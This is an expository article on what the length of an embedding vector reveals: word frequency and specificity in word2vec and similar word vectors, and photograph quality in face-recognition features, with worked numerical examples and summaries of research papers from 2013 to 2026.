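# Embedding norm as a sign of word frequency and image quality

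## What the norm of an embedding is and how it enters a prediction

An embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that a neural network uses to represent something such as a word, a photograph or a person whose face it has to recognise. The numbers start as random values, and training gradually adjusts them to improve the network's predictions. Nobody decides in advance what any single number should mean. The vector can be pictured as an arrow in space, and the arrow's length is the embedding's norm. People who work with embeddings often discard the length and mostly care about the direction, because things with similar meanings or similar looks tend to point the same way.

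The length of a vector seems to carry information too. Words that were common in the training text often have longer vectors than rare words, and clear photographs of faces often have longer vectors than blurred ones, though there are many exceptions. Since the 2010s, researchers have tried to work out when a short vector does indicate a rare word or a poor image, why training would produce this link, and how it affects the words, people and photographs with short vectors.

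### Length and direction

The norm of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For the vector (3, 4), it is √(9 + 16) = 5. Dividing the vector by its norm gives its direction, (0.6, 0.8), which is a vector of length 1. The vector (6, 8) has the same direction but a norm of 10. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but the arithmetic is the same.

Simple word vectors made of counts show why length might follow frequency, since a word that occurs more often generally has larger counts and so a longer vector. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (2025), a textbook by Jurafsky and Martin, a word's vector records how often it occurs near "pie", "data" and "computer" in Wikipedia. The vector for "digital" is (5, 1683, 1670) and the vector for "information" is (5, 3982, 3325). They point in almost the same direction, but the first has a norm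 of about 2,371 and the second about 5,188, because "information" occurs more often near "data" and "computer".

Unlike counts, the entries of a neural network's embeddings can be negative, and arithmetic alone does not make a common word's vector long. If common words do have long vectors, we need to explain what in training caused it.

### From vectors to a prediction

A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word that it treats as one unit. It computes a single vector, the feature, from the text so far. It also stores one vector for every token it could produce. To score a token, the model multiplies the feature and the token's vector entry by entry and adds up the results, which gives their dot product. Many models then add a constant for that token, the bias. A classifier that assigns photographs to people works the same way, with people in place of tokens.

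The dot product of two vectors always equals the product of their norms and the cosine of the angle between them. So the score of a word or class can be written like this:

score = (norm of its vector) × (norm of the feature) × (cosine of the angle between them) + bias

The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results, so an answer that scores one point higher than another is about 2.7 times as probable. The standard training loss, called the softmax loss, increases as the probability the network gives the right answer falls.

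Nguyen and Chiang (2017), in *Improving Lexical Choice in Neural Machine Translation*, split the formula into these terms and interpreted each one. The cosine measures how well a word fits the context. The bias makes a word more or less likely in every context. The feature's norm makes the whole distribution sharper or flatter. The norm of the word's own vector also affects how readily the model produces the word, and this is the term that can harm predictions.

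Suppose a model has to finish "He rowed ashore in a small ..." by choosing between two candidates, with the feature (3, 4) and no bias term. The numbers are invented.

| Candidate | Vector | Norm | Cosine with the feature | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| skiff | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| boat | (0.8, 0.6) | 1 | 0.96 | 4.8 |
| boat, lengthened by a quarter | (1, 0.75) | 1.25 | 0.96 | 6 |

With equal norms, "skiff" gets 55% and "boat" gets 45%. Making the vector for "boat" a quarter longer, without changing its direction, raises "boat" to 73%, even though "skiff" still has the better direction. The cosine column doesn't show this effect of length, because the value for "boat" is 0.96 in both rows.

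The norm multiplies the cosine, so the effect of a longer vector depends on the context, whereas the bias adds the same amount to the score in every context. If the feature were (−3, 4), it would be at right angles to the vector for "boat", the score would be 0, and lengthening the vector would change nothing. If the feature were (−4, 3), the cosine would be negative, and lengthening the vector would lower the score from −1.4 to −1.75. A long vector therefore helps a word most in contexts where it fits almost as well as a competing word does, as happens with near-synonyms and surnames.

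The norm of the feature affects the scores of all candidates. Doubling the feature from (3, 4) to (6, 8), while keeping the longer "boat", raises the scores from 5 and 6 to 10 and 12. The order is the same, but the probability of "boat" rises to 88%. Halving the original feature instead lowers it to 62%. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) states the general rule that a shorter feature gives a less confident softmax output, whatever the class vectors are. As the feature shrinks towards zero, the candidates' probabilities become equal or, in a model with biases, approach those given by the biases alone.

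This suggests one reason a poor photograph might get a short feature. When a network cannot identify the person in a picture, spreading its probability gives a lower softmax loss than assigning 99% to the wrong person, and a short feature is one way to spread it. Whether networks do this in practice has to be tested experimentally.

### Dot product and cosine similarity

The dot product of two embeddings depends on their lengths as well as the angle between them. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by both norms, which leaves only the cosine of the angle. It runs from 1 for embeddings pointing the same way, through 0 for those at right angles, to −1 for opposite ones. Jurafsky and Martin prefer cosine similarity because the raw dot product favours long vectors, and frequent words have long vectors. They argue that a measure of similar meaning should not depend on how common a word is.

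In other settings, the bias towards frequent items may be useful. Google's *Candidate generation overview*, part of a course on recommender systems, explains that items that appear very often in training, such as popular YouTube videos, tend to have large norms, so a dot product will recommend them more. The course advises using the dot product when popularity should affect recommendations.

A system can also normalise only one of the two vectors. *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?* (Feng and Watanabe, 2026) sets out four options for a search engine that compares a query with documents, which are to normalise both vectors, neither, only the query, or only the document. For a fixed query, these give only two rankings, one affected by the documents' norms and one not, because the query's norm multiplies every score by the same amount and cannot change their order. In the rowing example,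 the feature was the query and the candidates were stored word vectors, but in document search the candidates are also computed from input, so the length of a computed vector can affect the ranking. The query's norm still matters during training, because it changes how sharp the softmax is and so how strongly each example corrects the network.

Discarding an embedding's norm is not always safe. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024) shows that the cosine similarity of learned embeddings can be arbitrary, because training may fix their dot products without fixing the vectors themselves. The paper explains that people discard the norm because they believe it matters less than the direction.

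For example, suppose we double the first entry of every word vector in the two-word model and halve the first entry of every feature. The feature becomes (1.5, 4), "skiff" becomes (1.2, 0.8) and "boat", at its original length, becomes (1.6, 0.6). The scores are still 5 and 4.8, so the model makes the same predictions. But the cosine similarity of the two words rises from 0.96 to 0.97, and their norms, which were equal, become 1.44 and 1.71.

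So the norms have the same weakness as the angles, because two models could make the same predictions but differ in which of two words has the longer vector. A norm is meaningful only in comparison with other norms in the same model, and only because training tends to reach some solutions and not others. This is a good reason to be wary of any claim that a norm inherently measures frequency or anything else.

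### Stored vectors and computed features

The vectors discussed here are of two kinds that are often confused. Some are parameters, which the network adjusts during training and which stay fixed afterwards. Others exist only while the network processes a particular input.

The most familiar kind of embedding is the stored vector of a word or token. A language model can have two for each token, an input vector that represents the token in the text the model reads and an output vector that the model uses to score the token as the next one. In Pythia, a family of open research models, the two tables that store these vectors make up 73% of the parameters in the smallest version (70 million parameters) and about 9% in the 2.8-billion-parameter version, according to *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026). *Using the Output Embedding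 to Improve Language Models* (2016) recommended using one table for both jobs. Models that do this have "tied" vectors.

Small language models often still tie their input and output embeddings, while large ones often do not. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 among the tied models and DeepSeek-V3 and OLMo 2 among the untied. In the Qwen3 family, models with up to 4 billion parameters tie their embeddings and those with 8 billion or more do not.

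"The norm of a word's embedding" is ambiguous unless it is clear whether the input or the output vector was measured. *Representational Capacity* (2026) reports that in untied models the input and output vectors of the same token are close to perpendicular, so there is little reason to expect their norms to agree. In tied models, the shared vector resembles an output vector more than an input vector. Lopardo and colleagues attribute this to stronger corrections from the output side early in training.

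A classifier stores one vector for each class, called the class vector. In a face recognition network, each class is a person. A token's output vector is also a class vector, with the token as the class, so findings about faces and findings about words can bear on each other. Both kinds of vector can reflect how often the class appeared in training. *SphereFace* (2017), a paper on face recognition, treats the norm of a class vector as a prior learned from the training set and argues for removing it.

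The network computes a new feature for each input, unlike a class vector, so two photographs of one person give two features, which may differ in norm as well as direction. In *ArcFace* (2018), Deng, Guo and colleagues trained a face network on 5.8 million images of 85,000 people, which gives 85,000 class vectors and a feature of 512 numbers for every image. A single photograph has no frequency, so the norm of its feature cannot reflect how often the network saw it, as the norm of a word's vector might. It can reflect how clear the photograph is, or how much it resembles the training photographs. *Additive Margin Softmax for Face Verification* (2018) notes that the features of low-quality face images usually have small norms.

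The kinds are also used differently after training. A language model keeps its output vectors, and their norms affect every prediction it makes. A face recognition system usually discards its class vectors, because the people it has to recognise were not in the training set. A short class vector can then harm recognition only through its effect on the network during training. The system compares the features of two photographs, typically by cosine similarity, which ignores their lengths. A feature's length can therefore be used for other purposes, such as flagging a bad photograph.

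### The long tail, weight decay and cosine losses

A few words make up much of any text, and a collection of face photographs may have hundreds of pictures of some people and only a handful of others. The long tail consists of the many words or classes that each have very few training examples. If norm does follow frequency, their stored vectors are short, and the "skiff" calculation shows how that could put them at a disadvantage.

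Weight decay, a training rule that shrinks every parameter slightly at every step, may be one cause of the link between norm and frequency. If it removes 0.01% per step, a vector of norm 5 that gets no other updates for 10,000 steps ends up with a norm of about 1.8. The input vector of a common token is updated constantly, which can make up for the shrinkage, while the input vector of a rare token mostly isn't. The effect on output vectors is harder to predict, because the softmax loss also pushes each one slightly whenever it belongs to a wrong answer. Weight decay acts on parameters, so it can affect a feature's norm only indirectly, through the network that computes the feature.

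A cosine loss is any training loss that depends on embeddings only through their cosine similarity. Deng and colleagues derive one from the score formula by setting the bias to zero, scaling every class vector to norm 1, and scaling every feature to the same fixed length, 64 in their case. The score is then 64 times the cosine, so neither a person with many photographs nor a sharp photograph can score higher because of a longer vector.

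The feature that the network produces before the rescaling still has a length, and that length changes during training. *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning* (Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues, 2025) explains why. Changing a vector's length doesn't change a cosine loss, so the gradient is always perpendicular to the vector, and a perpendicular step makes the vector longer. For example, moving (3, 4), which has a norm of 5, by one unit in the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6) gives (2.2, 4.6), which has a norm of about 5.1. A vector that gets many such updates keeps growing.

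## Word vectors, 2013–2023: norm, word frequency and specificity of meaning

Much of the early evidence on norms comes from word2vec, a small neural network that learns a vector for each word from a large amount of text. Vectors built from word counts are long for common words, as the "digital" and "information" example showed. In word2vec, by contrast, the most common words, such as "the" and "of", have some of the shortest vectors, and fairly uncommon words with a narrow use have the longest.

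### How skip-gram learns a vector

Skip-gram, one version of word2vec, learns by predicting a word's neighbours. It gives every word an input vector, used to predict the word's neighbours, and an output vector, used when the word is itself the neighbour being predicted. The program moves through the text one word at a time. At "rowed" in "he rowed ashore", it adjusts the vectors to raise the score of the pair "rowed" and "ashore", which is the dot product of the input vector of "rowed" and the output vector of "ashore".

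A softmax could turn these scores into probabilities, but it would have to sum over the whole vocabulary for every pair, and a vocabulary can run to millions of words. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, replaced the softmax with a cheaper task called negative sampling. The model sees the real pair along with a few fake pairs, in which a random word stands in for the neighbour, and has to tell real from fake. The sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), turns each dot product into a probability that the pair is real. For a word with input vector u, training then maximises

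log σ(u · v_real) + the sum over the fake words of log σ(−u · v_fake)

where each v is an output vector. Two to five fakes per real pair are enough for a large text, and a small one needs 5 to 20. The program picks fakes in proportion to word frequency raised to the power 3/4, so a word 10,000 times as common as another turns up as a fake 1,000 times as often.

Each real pair adds a small multiple of the neighbour's output vector to the word's vector u, and each fake pair subtracts a small multiple of the fake word's output vector. These multiples shrink as the model gets better at telling real pairs from fake ones. If a word always has similar neighbours, the additions point in similar directions and u grows long, but if its neighbours have little in common, many of the additions cancel.

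The program also skips many occurrences of common words, dropping each with probability 1 − √(t/f), where f is the word's share of the text and t is about 0.00001. "The" makes up about 5.9% of English text, so the program drops nearly 99% of its occurrences. Mikolov and colleagues found that this made training 2 to 10 times faster and improved the vectors of less frequent words.

After training, people usually keep the input vectors and discard the output vectors. The standard test was solving analogies, where the vector for "Madrid" minus "Spain" plus "France" should have a higher cosine similarity to "Paris" than to any other word. Normalised vectors did better on these tests, so most users ignored length.

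### Long and short vectors in physics abstracts

Some users on the word2vec discussion forum thought a vector's length merely reflected how often the word appeared, while others thought it also depended on how similar the word's contexts were. Schakel and Wilson (2015), in *Measuring Word Significance using Distributed Representations of Words*, tested this with skip-gram on the titles and abstracts of about 29,000 papers in theoretical high-energy physics. The text had 3.2 million tokens and about 44,000 distinct terms, half of which occurred only once. They trained 100-dimensional vectors with 20 passes over the text.

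The names of the months made a useful test, because these abstracts mention a month mostly to say when a conference or school took place. The exception is "may", which is usually a verb. Here are some of their measurements, in order of frequency:

| Word | Occurrences | Norm |
|---|---|---|
| october | 11 | 3.83 |
| march | 37 | 4.90 |
| june | 73 | 5.95 |
| school | 114 | 5.97 |
| inflation | 571 | 4.64 |
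| may | 2,229 | 2.23 |
| black | 6,011 | 3.24 |
| theory | 27,702 | 1.90 |
| the | 257,866 | 1.49 |

Among the months other than "may", the norm rises with frequency. "May" is about 30 times as frequent as "june" but its vector is less than half as long. "Black" occurs more often than "may" and still has a longer vector, presumably because physicists mostly write it before "hole".

Over the whole vocabulary, the average norm rises until a word has about 30 occurrences and then falls. Schakel and Wilson attribute the rise to uncommon words typically appearing in similar contexts, so that each further occurrence lengthens the vector. They argue that the norm falls for very common words because these appear in many different contexts, which pull the vector in different directions and leave a short average. Among sufficiently frequent words, proper nouns have clearly longer vectors than function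 words (words like "of" and "which").

This collection of text is small and unusual, though. In any natural text, common words also have varied contexts, so measuring more words can't separate the effect of frequency from the effect of varied contexts.

### Changing the text to separate the two effects

Wilson and Schakel (2015), in *Controlled Experiments for Word Embeddings*, avoided this problem by editing the training text. In 482 million words of Wikipedia, they replaced chosen words with invented pseudowords. Each occurrence of "cat", for example, becomes CAT_1 with a probability of about one half, CAT_2 with a probability of about one quarter, and so on. The pseudowords then have very different frequencies but nearly the same contexts. They trained the other version of word2vec, CBOW, which predicts a word from its neighbours, for 10 passes without skipping common words.

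For each word tested, the norm rose roughly linearly with frequency, which is good evidence that frequency itself affects the norm. If one word had a longer vector than another at the same frequency, it generally had a longer one at other frequencies too.

They also scattered a meaningless word, VOID, at random through the text, so that its neighbours were a random sample of all words. The pseudowords made from VOID had a norm of about 2.5 regardless of their frequency. So in this model, repetition lengthens a word's vector only if the word's contexts have something in common.

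In a second experiment, Wilson and Schakel held frequency fixed and varied the contexts. They made seven pseudowords from each of eight words, all equally frequent, and placed a share of their occurrences, from none to all, at random points in the text. The norm fell roughly linearly as that share grew. When all occurrences were placed at random, the vector was also almost perpendicular to the original word's vector.

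These results are all for input vectors. Wilson and Schakel also measured the output vectors and found that they had very different properties, which they left for others to investigate. They excluded every word with fewer than 128 occurrences, so the experiment doesn't cover very rare words.

### Norm as information gain

Neither experiment shows what the norm measures. Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira (2022) proposed in *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain* that the squared norm of a skip-gram vector measures how much information the word carries about the words around it.

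Suppose you know only the overall frequencies of words in a text and have to guess a neighbour of some hidden word. Then someone reveals the hidden word. If it is "the", your guess barely changes. If it is "skiff", you expect "water" much more than before. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the size of the change:

KL(w) = the sum over all neighbours c of p(c | w) × log( p(c | w) / p(c) )

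Here p(c) is the share of c in the whole text and p(c | w) is its share among the neighbours of w. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same. Here is an invented text in which every neighbour is one of three words:

| Neighbour | Whole text | Near "boat" | Near "skiff" |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| water | 20% | 25% | 35% |
| money | 20% | 15% | 5% |

"The" contributes nothing, since its share never changes. For "boat" the sum is 0.25 × log(1.25) + 0.15 × log(0.75), using natural logarithms, which is about 0.013. For "skiff" it is 0.35 × log(1.75) + 0.05 × log(0.25), or about 0.127. "Skiff" carries about ten times as much information, so its squared norm should be about ten times as large and its vector about 3.2 times as long. The calculation doesn't use how often "boat" or "skiff" appears in the text, so a rare word gets a high value only if its neighbours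 are unusual.

The link to the norm comes from what a perfectly trained skip-gram model would do. Given a pair, the best possible guess at the probability that it is real is p(c | w) / (p(c | w) + k q(c)), where k is the number of fakes and q is the distribution they come from. Setting this equal to the sigmoid of the dot product and rearranging gives

p(c | w) = k × q(c) × e^(u_w · v_c)

So, with the output vectors fixed, the input vector u_w determines the whole distribution of neighbours. Let u_0 be the input vector that would produce the overall word distribution. A word like "the" should sit close to u_0, and words with more unusual neighbours should sit further away. For words that are not too far away, the divergence is approximately a squared distance:

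2 KL(w) ≈ (u_w − u_0)ᵀ G (u_w − u_0)

G is the covariance matrix of the output vectors, with each word weighted by its frequency. It gives distance more weight in the directions where output vectors vary most. Strictly, the theory describes the length of a shifted and stretched vector. It applies to the plain norm only to the extent that the shift and the stretch have little effect on length.

In practice they seem to matter little. Oyama and colleagues trained skip-gram for 100 passes on text8, a standard sample of 17 million words of English. Among the 1,820 words with more than 1,000 occurrences, the divergence accounted for 83% of the variation in the plain squared norm, while the logarithm of word frequency accounted for only about 40%. The full formula predicts a slope of 1. They measured 0.91 when they estimated u_0 from "the", "of" and "and", but 1.38, a fairly loose fit, when they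 used the frequency-weighted average of all the input vectors.

The theory fit much worse when extended to the features that language models compute for each token in a sentence, where the divergence compares the model's prediction with the overall word distribution. The divergence accounted for 56% of the variation in squared norm in RoBERTa, 11% in Llama 2 and 5% in GPT-2.

### Taking frequency out of the comparison

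Measuring the divergence from real text makes rare words seem more specific than they are. Oyama and colleagues counted ten neighbours on each side of a word, so a word that occurs ten times has only 200 neighbours. Even if the word were placed in the text at random, those 200 neighbours couldn't match the overall distribution of a vocabulary of 254,000 words.

To measure this error, they shuffled the text ten times and computed the divergence again. Shuffling keeps every word's frequency but destroys its contexts, so with unlimited text the divergence would be zero. For rare words it was still very large. They corrected the original divergence by subtracting the shuffled value. Retraining the vectors on every shuffled text would have taken too much computation, so to correct the norms they sorted words into narrow frequency bands and subtracted each band's 3rd-percentile norm from the norms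 of its words.

The correction made the norm a better guide to meaning. The squared norm's score for separating proper nouns from verbs rose from 0.66 to 0.84, on a standard measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

Another test was to pick the more general of two words, such as "cat" over "munchkin". General words are usually more common, so a method can score well just by picking the more common word. To control for this, the researchers split the pairs by whether the general word was the more common one. Always choosing the more common word gets 100% on the pairs where it was and 0% on the rest. Choosing the word with the smaller squared norm got 94% and 25%, which shows how strongly the raw norm depends on frequency. With the correction, it got 76% and 62%. These scores are modest but above chance on both groups, so part of the norm tracks specificity rather than frequency.

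### A theory with the opposite prediction

Arora, Li and colleagues (2015), in *RAND-WALK*, had already offered a theory of word vectors, and it implies that common words have long ones. They imagine a text as the product of a topic vector that drifts slowly and at random. At each step, a word appears with a probability proportional to e raised to the dot product of the topic vector and the word's vector. If the topic vector is equally likely to point in any direction, it follows that

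log p(w) = ‖w‖² / (2d) − log Z

where d is the number of entries in the vector and Z is a constant. The squared norm rises in a straight line with the logarithm of frequency.

The two theories make different assumptions about where a model stores word frequency. In Arora and colleagues' model, a word's frequency depends only on its vector, so common words must have long vectors. In skip-gram, common words are also drawn often as negative samples, which puts frequency into the factor q(c), outside the exponent. The vectors then only have to encode how a word's contexts differ from the average.

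Yokoi, Kurita and colleagues (2024) worked out this contrast in detail in *Zipfian Whitening*, calling the first kind of model "uniform" and the second "Zipfian", after Zipf's law, which describes the extremely uneven distribution of word frequencies. They put models trained with the ordinary softmax loss, including language models, in the uniform group. If that is right, results about skip-gram vectors shouldn't be applied to a language model's token vectors, or vice versa.

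I would not treat the division as proven for real models, since both derivations assume an idealised one.

 

### Using the norm to weight words in a sentence

The simplest way to represent a sentence is to average the vectors of its words, which gives words with larger norms more influence. For example, the average of (3, 0) and (0, 1) is (1.5, 0.5), which points mostly in the direction of (3, 0). Comparing sentences by cosine similarity doesn't remove this effect, because the word norms have already influenced the direction of the average.

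Yokoi and colleagues use this to improve sentence comparisons by adjusting word vectors after training. People often subtract the average vector from every word vector and then rescale the results so that they vary equally in all directions, which is called whitening. The ordinary average counts "the" and "scintillation" equally, so rare words dominate it. Yokoi and colleagues instead weight each word by its frequency in both steps. The weighted average lies close to the vectors of common words, so subtracting it shortens those vectors more than the vectors of rare words.

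They scored each method by how well its similarities between sentences matched human ratings, with 100 as a perfect match:

| Word vectors | Unprocessed | Ordinary whitening | Frequency-weighted whitening |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 46.2 | 52.2 | 66.9 |
| word2vec | 57.0 | 56.0 | 66.5 |

GloVe is another widely used set of word vectors. After the weighted whitening, the rarer words among its 500 most common had larger norms. Whitening changes directions as well as lengths, so the better scores can't be attributed to the norms alone.

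Wada, Hirakawa and colleagues (2025), in *Static Word Embeddings for Sentence Semantic Representation*, obtained a similar pattern through training. For each word, they ran a large sentence-embedding network on 100 sentences containing it and averaged the word's features into one stored vector. They then removed some of the main directions of variation and trained the vectors so that averaging them reproduced the large network's similarities between sentences.

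Training shortened the vectors of common words, although it was not explicitly designed to. Among the 10,000 most frequent words of a standard English collection, the rank correlation between norm and rarity rose from 0.39 to 0.43 after the first step and 0.49 after the second. Proper nouns had the longest vectors on average, and articles, prepositions and numerals lost the most length relative to them. The method is useful because it takes little compute. On one benchmark it took 0.4 seconds on an ordinary processor, compared with 52.7 seconds for the large network, and scored 83.1, compared with the network's 87.2.

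Other systems shorten the vectors of common words by a fixed rule, multiplying each vector by 0.001 / (0.001 + p), where p is the word's share of the text. The vector for "the" keeps about 1.7% of its length, while the vector for a one-in-a-million word keeps 99.9%. In 2020, machine translation researchers used word-vector norms to order training sentences from easy to hard.

### When rare words do have short vectors

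Under the information-gain theory, rare words should tend to have long vectors, but the rarest words on Schakel and Wilson's curve have short ones. Oyama and colleagues trained skip-gram twice on a Wikipedia text of 2.4 billion tokens, once with 10 passes and once with 100. With 100 passes, the squared norm followed the divergence, as it had on text8. With 10 passes, that relation broke down, and among words with fewer than about 100 occurrences, rarer words had shorter vectors. The longer run took about eight days of processor time and the shorter one about 20 hours, which is one reason most people's vectors come from short runs.

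They attribute the drop to too little training. Their input vectors started with random entries between −1/600 and 1/600, which gives a 300-dimensional vector a norm of about 0.017. Vectors grow from there during training, and a rare word's vector gets few updates. The skip-gram objective has no penalty on long vectors, so weight decay isn't needed to explain why rare words have short vectors.

A rough calculation supports this. In the physics abstracts, the curve turned at about 30 occurrences over 20 passes, so the model had visited such a word about 600 times. In the 10-pass Wikipedia run, it turned at about 100 occurrences, or 1,000 visits. The numbers of visits are close, even though a word at the turning point makes up a share of the text more than 200 times as large in the physics abstracts as in Wikipedia. With 100 passes, even a word with 10 occurrences gets 1,000 visits, and the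 drop disappeared among the plotted words, all of which occurred at least 10 times.

But more training passes don't make a very rare word's vector reliable. Each pass repeats the same few neighbours, and the shuffling test showed that so small a set looks specific even when it arose by chance.

The pseudoword results are harder to explain with the theory. CAT_1 and CAT_5 have the same contexts, so a perfectly trained model should give them nearly the same norm, but Wilson and Schakel found that norm kept rising with frequency among words with thousands of occurrences. They used CBOW and only 10 passes, and either choice could explain the rise. Training skip-gram on the same pseudowords for 100 passes would test this directly, but neither group reports doing so.

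Zhou and Bollegala (2022), in *On the Curious Case of ℓ2 norm of Sense Embeddings*, trained a separate vector for each meaning of a word, such as the river and money senses of "bank", on SemCor, a text in which people have labelled the sense of each word. The squared norm rose with the logarithm of the sense's frequency, with a correlation of 0.44 for both skip-gram and GloVe. Picking the sense with the longest skip-gram vector identified a word's most frequent sense 95.6% of the time, compared with 77.9% for the best earlier method. This tests whether the norm recovers sense counts from the training text, so it doesn't show that the method would work on new text.

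Their result is uncertain support for the formula of Arora and colleagues, which they extend to senses, because SemCor is small and half of its ambiguous words occur nine times or fewer. Most senses would then be on the rising part of the skip-gram curve, where a longer vector mainly means more training. The correlation was also near zero (about −0.01) for sense vectors made by averaging the features of BERT, a language model.

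The norm of a skip-gram input vector rises with word frequency for words that the model processes fewer than roughly a thousand times in training. Above that count, the norm falls with frequency, and a common word like "the" has a shorter vector than most words a thousand times rarer.

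## Face recognition, 2016–2018: poor photographs get low-norm features

Face recognition networks compute features from each photograph instead of looking up stored vectors as word2vec does. Between 2016 and 2018, several research groups found that poor photographs tend to get features with low norms. Most concluded that the norm should not affect the training loss.

### Trained on known people, used on strangers

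The face recognition system at a border gate has almost certainly not been trained on photographs of the traveller it is checking. Engineers still train such systems to classify a fixed set of known people. In *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks in the Face of Caricature*, Hill, Parde and colleagues (2018) trained a network on about 5.7 million photographs of 58,020 people. The network computed a feature of 512 numbers for each photograph, and a final layer scored that feature against one class vector per person. After training, they removed the final layer and compared photographs by the cosine similarity of their features. A working system accepts two photographs as the same person if the similarity is above a chosen threshold.

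In training, the network only has to score the right person above the others, which it can do even if one person's photographs spread over a wide range of directions. Comparing photographs of people who weren't in the training data is harder. Ideally, according to *SphereFace*, the two least similar photographs of one person are still closer together than the two most similar photographs of different people. The softmax loss also depends on the norms of the features, which cosine similarity ignores, so training can lower the loss by changing norms without making the network better at comparing faces.

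### The images nearest the origin

Parde, Castillo and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Convolutional Neural Network Features and the Original Image*, studied how much information about the original image survives in a feature. They used two face recognition networks, one with features of 320 numbers and one with 512, and a test set of 25,800 images of 500 people. They dropped 1,298 images on which one of the networks or the head pose estimation software failed, leaving 24,502.

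The features kept a good deal of information about the original images. Given only the features, a simple linear classifier could estimate how far a head was turned to the side, with an error of 8 to 9 degrees. It could also tell still photographs from video frames, with 87% accuracy for one network and 93% for the other. The video frames tended to come from worse sources, such as security cameras, so the features seemed to carry information about image quality.

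Parde and colleagues found the link between norm and image quality by accident. They plotted all the features on a flat map, using a method that places similar features near each other, and noticed that the images in the middle were very poor. They then ranked the images by the norm of their full features, which is the distance from the point where every entry is zero. In the 320-number network, the 129 images with the lowest norms showed extreme side views, covered faces, blur and distortion, and some had no identifiable face at all. The caption gives these as 0.05% of the images, but 129 out of 24,502 is about 0.5%.

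To see whether the pattern held further out, they looked at batches of images from the 20th, 50th and 90th percentiles of distance. They judged that face quality "seems to increase" with distance. Their abstract makes the stronger claim that quality increased monotonically, never falling as distance grew.

Looking at pictures can support the first claim but not the second. A picture with no face in it is clearly a bad photograph of a face, so the evidence about the shortest features is convincing. But three batches can't show what happens between them, or among the longest 10% of features. Without quality ratings, they also can't show how often a good photograph gets a shorter feature than a bad one. Parde and colleagues could have run a rough numerical test by comparing the average norms of stills and video frames, since they already had those labels.

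The inspection showed that many different faults lead to a short feature. The norm may catch both blurred pictures and sharp pictures of the back of someone's head, which a measure of blur would miss. They suggested using the distance to screen out bad images, and speculated that large feature values reflect solid information about the person's identity.

### Pairs of short features match badly

A year later, Ranjan, Castillo and Chellappa (2017) tested how the norm relates to recognition accuracy instead of appearance, in *L2-constrained Softmax Loss for Discriminative Face Verification*. They used the IJB-A benchmark, which has 25,813 images of 500 people. About four fifths of the images are video frames. Its tests compare templates, which are groups of images of one person, rather than single images.

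They computed features with a network trained on the ordinary softmax loss and sorted the templates into three sets, with norms below 90, between 90 and 150, and above 150. They then measured how well the network told same-person pairs from different-person pairs in each of the six pairings of the sets, including each set with itself. It did very badly when both templates had low norms and best when both had high norms, with large gaps between the pairings. They published these results as curves, without figures for the gaps.

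The comparisons used cosine similarity, which ignores a feature's norm, so the directions of the short features must have been less reliable. In *Ring loss*, Zheng, Pal and Savvides (2018) give a geometric reason. If a disturbance in the image pushes a feature sideways by one unit, the feature turns by about 6 degrees if its norm is 10, but by about 27 degrees if its norm is 2. In a network trained on handwritten digits, they found that the short features of new images of the digit 8 were spread over a much wider range of angles than the long ones.

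For IJB-A, Ranjan and colleagues combine the features of a template's images into one vector. If they sorted the templates by the norm of that vector, a low norm could mean that the pictures were clear but very different, rather than poor. For example, two features of norm 100 at right angles have an average with a norm of about 71. Parde and colleagues rank single images, so their ranking doesn't have this problem.

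The cut-offs of 90 and 150, like any norms, apply only to the network that produced them.

### Why easy images might get longer features

Ranjan and colleagues attribute the low norms of poor photographs to the softmax loss. Face training sets contain many clear frontal pictures and few difficult ones. Once the network classifies a clear picture correctly, it can lower the loss further by lengthening that picture's feature, which wouldn't help with a misclassified picture. On their account, training therefore lengthens the features of easy images but does little for hard ones, so the norm tracks image quality.

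Yuan, Yang and Zhang (2017), in *Feature Incay for Representation Regularization*, prove the part about easy images. The softmax loss for one image, leaving out the biases, can be written as

loss = log( 1 + the sum over the wrong people of e^(their score − the right person's score) )

If the network classifies the image correctly, every difference in the exponents is negative. Lengthening the feature while the directions stay the same multiplies all the scores by the same factor, so every difference becomes more negative and the loss falls.

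The invented example below has two people, each with a class vector of norm 1. The clear photograph's feature has a cosine of 0.8 with the right person's vector and 0.5 with the wrong person's. The blurred photograph's cosines are 0.5 and 0.6, so the network misidentifies it.

| Photograph | Norm of feature | Probability of right person | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| clear | 5 | 82% | 0.20 |
| clear | 10 | 95% | 0.05 |
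| blurred | 10 | 27% | 1.31 |
| blurred | 5 | 38% | 0.97 |
| blurred | 1 | 48% | 0.74 |

A longer feature lowers the loss for the clear photograph, while a shorter one lowers it for the blurred photograph. When there are thousands of people to choose from, a slightly longer feature can sometimes lower the loss for a misclassified image too, if the right person ranks near the top, but beyond some length the loss always rises.

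The claim that training neglects hard images is less certain. Yuan and colleagues also show that the correction to a feature shrinks towards zero as the probability of the right person approaches 1. With ten classes and class vectors of norm 1, a feature of norm 10 that points straight at its class vector gets a probability above 99.9%. After that, an easy image has almost no influence on training, while a misclassified image still has a lot. So if training does neglect hard images, it is probably because they are rare, or because shortening a feature is an easier way to reduce the loss than learning to recognise a blurred face.

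A later result also fits the explanation badly. If easy images had lowered their loss by getting longer features, longer features should have lower losses. *MagFace* (2021) reports that, in a large face training set at the end of training with the softmax loss, an image's loss was almost independent of its feature's norm. However, the analysis covers only training images, and the network may have learned nearly all of those by then.

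Zheng and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and found that 3, 6 and 8, which are hard to tell apart, had long features, while 1, arguably the easiest digit, had the shortest. They argue that a long feature can sit at a wider angle from its class vector and still outscore features of other digits, which gives the hard digits more room. Norms can differ between classes in this way and still be lower for poor pictures within a class. A face feature's norm may therefore depend on who is in the photograph as well as on how clear the photograph is.

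### Fixing every feature's norm

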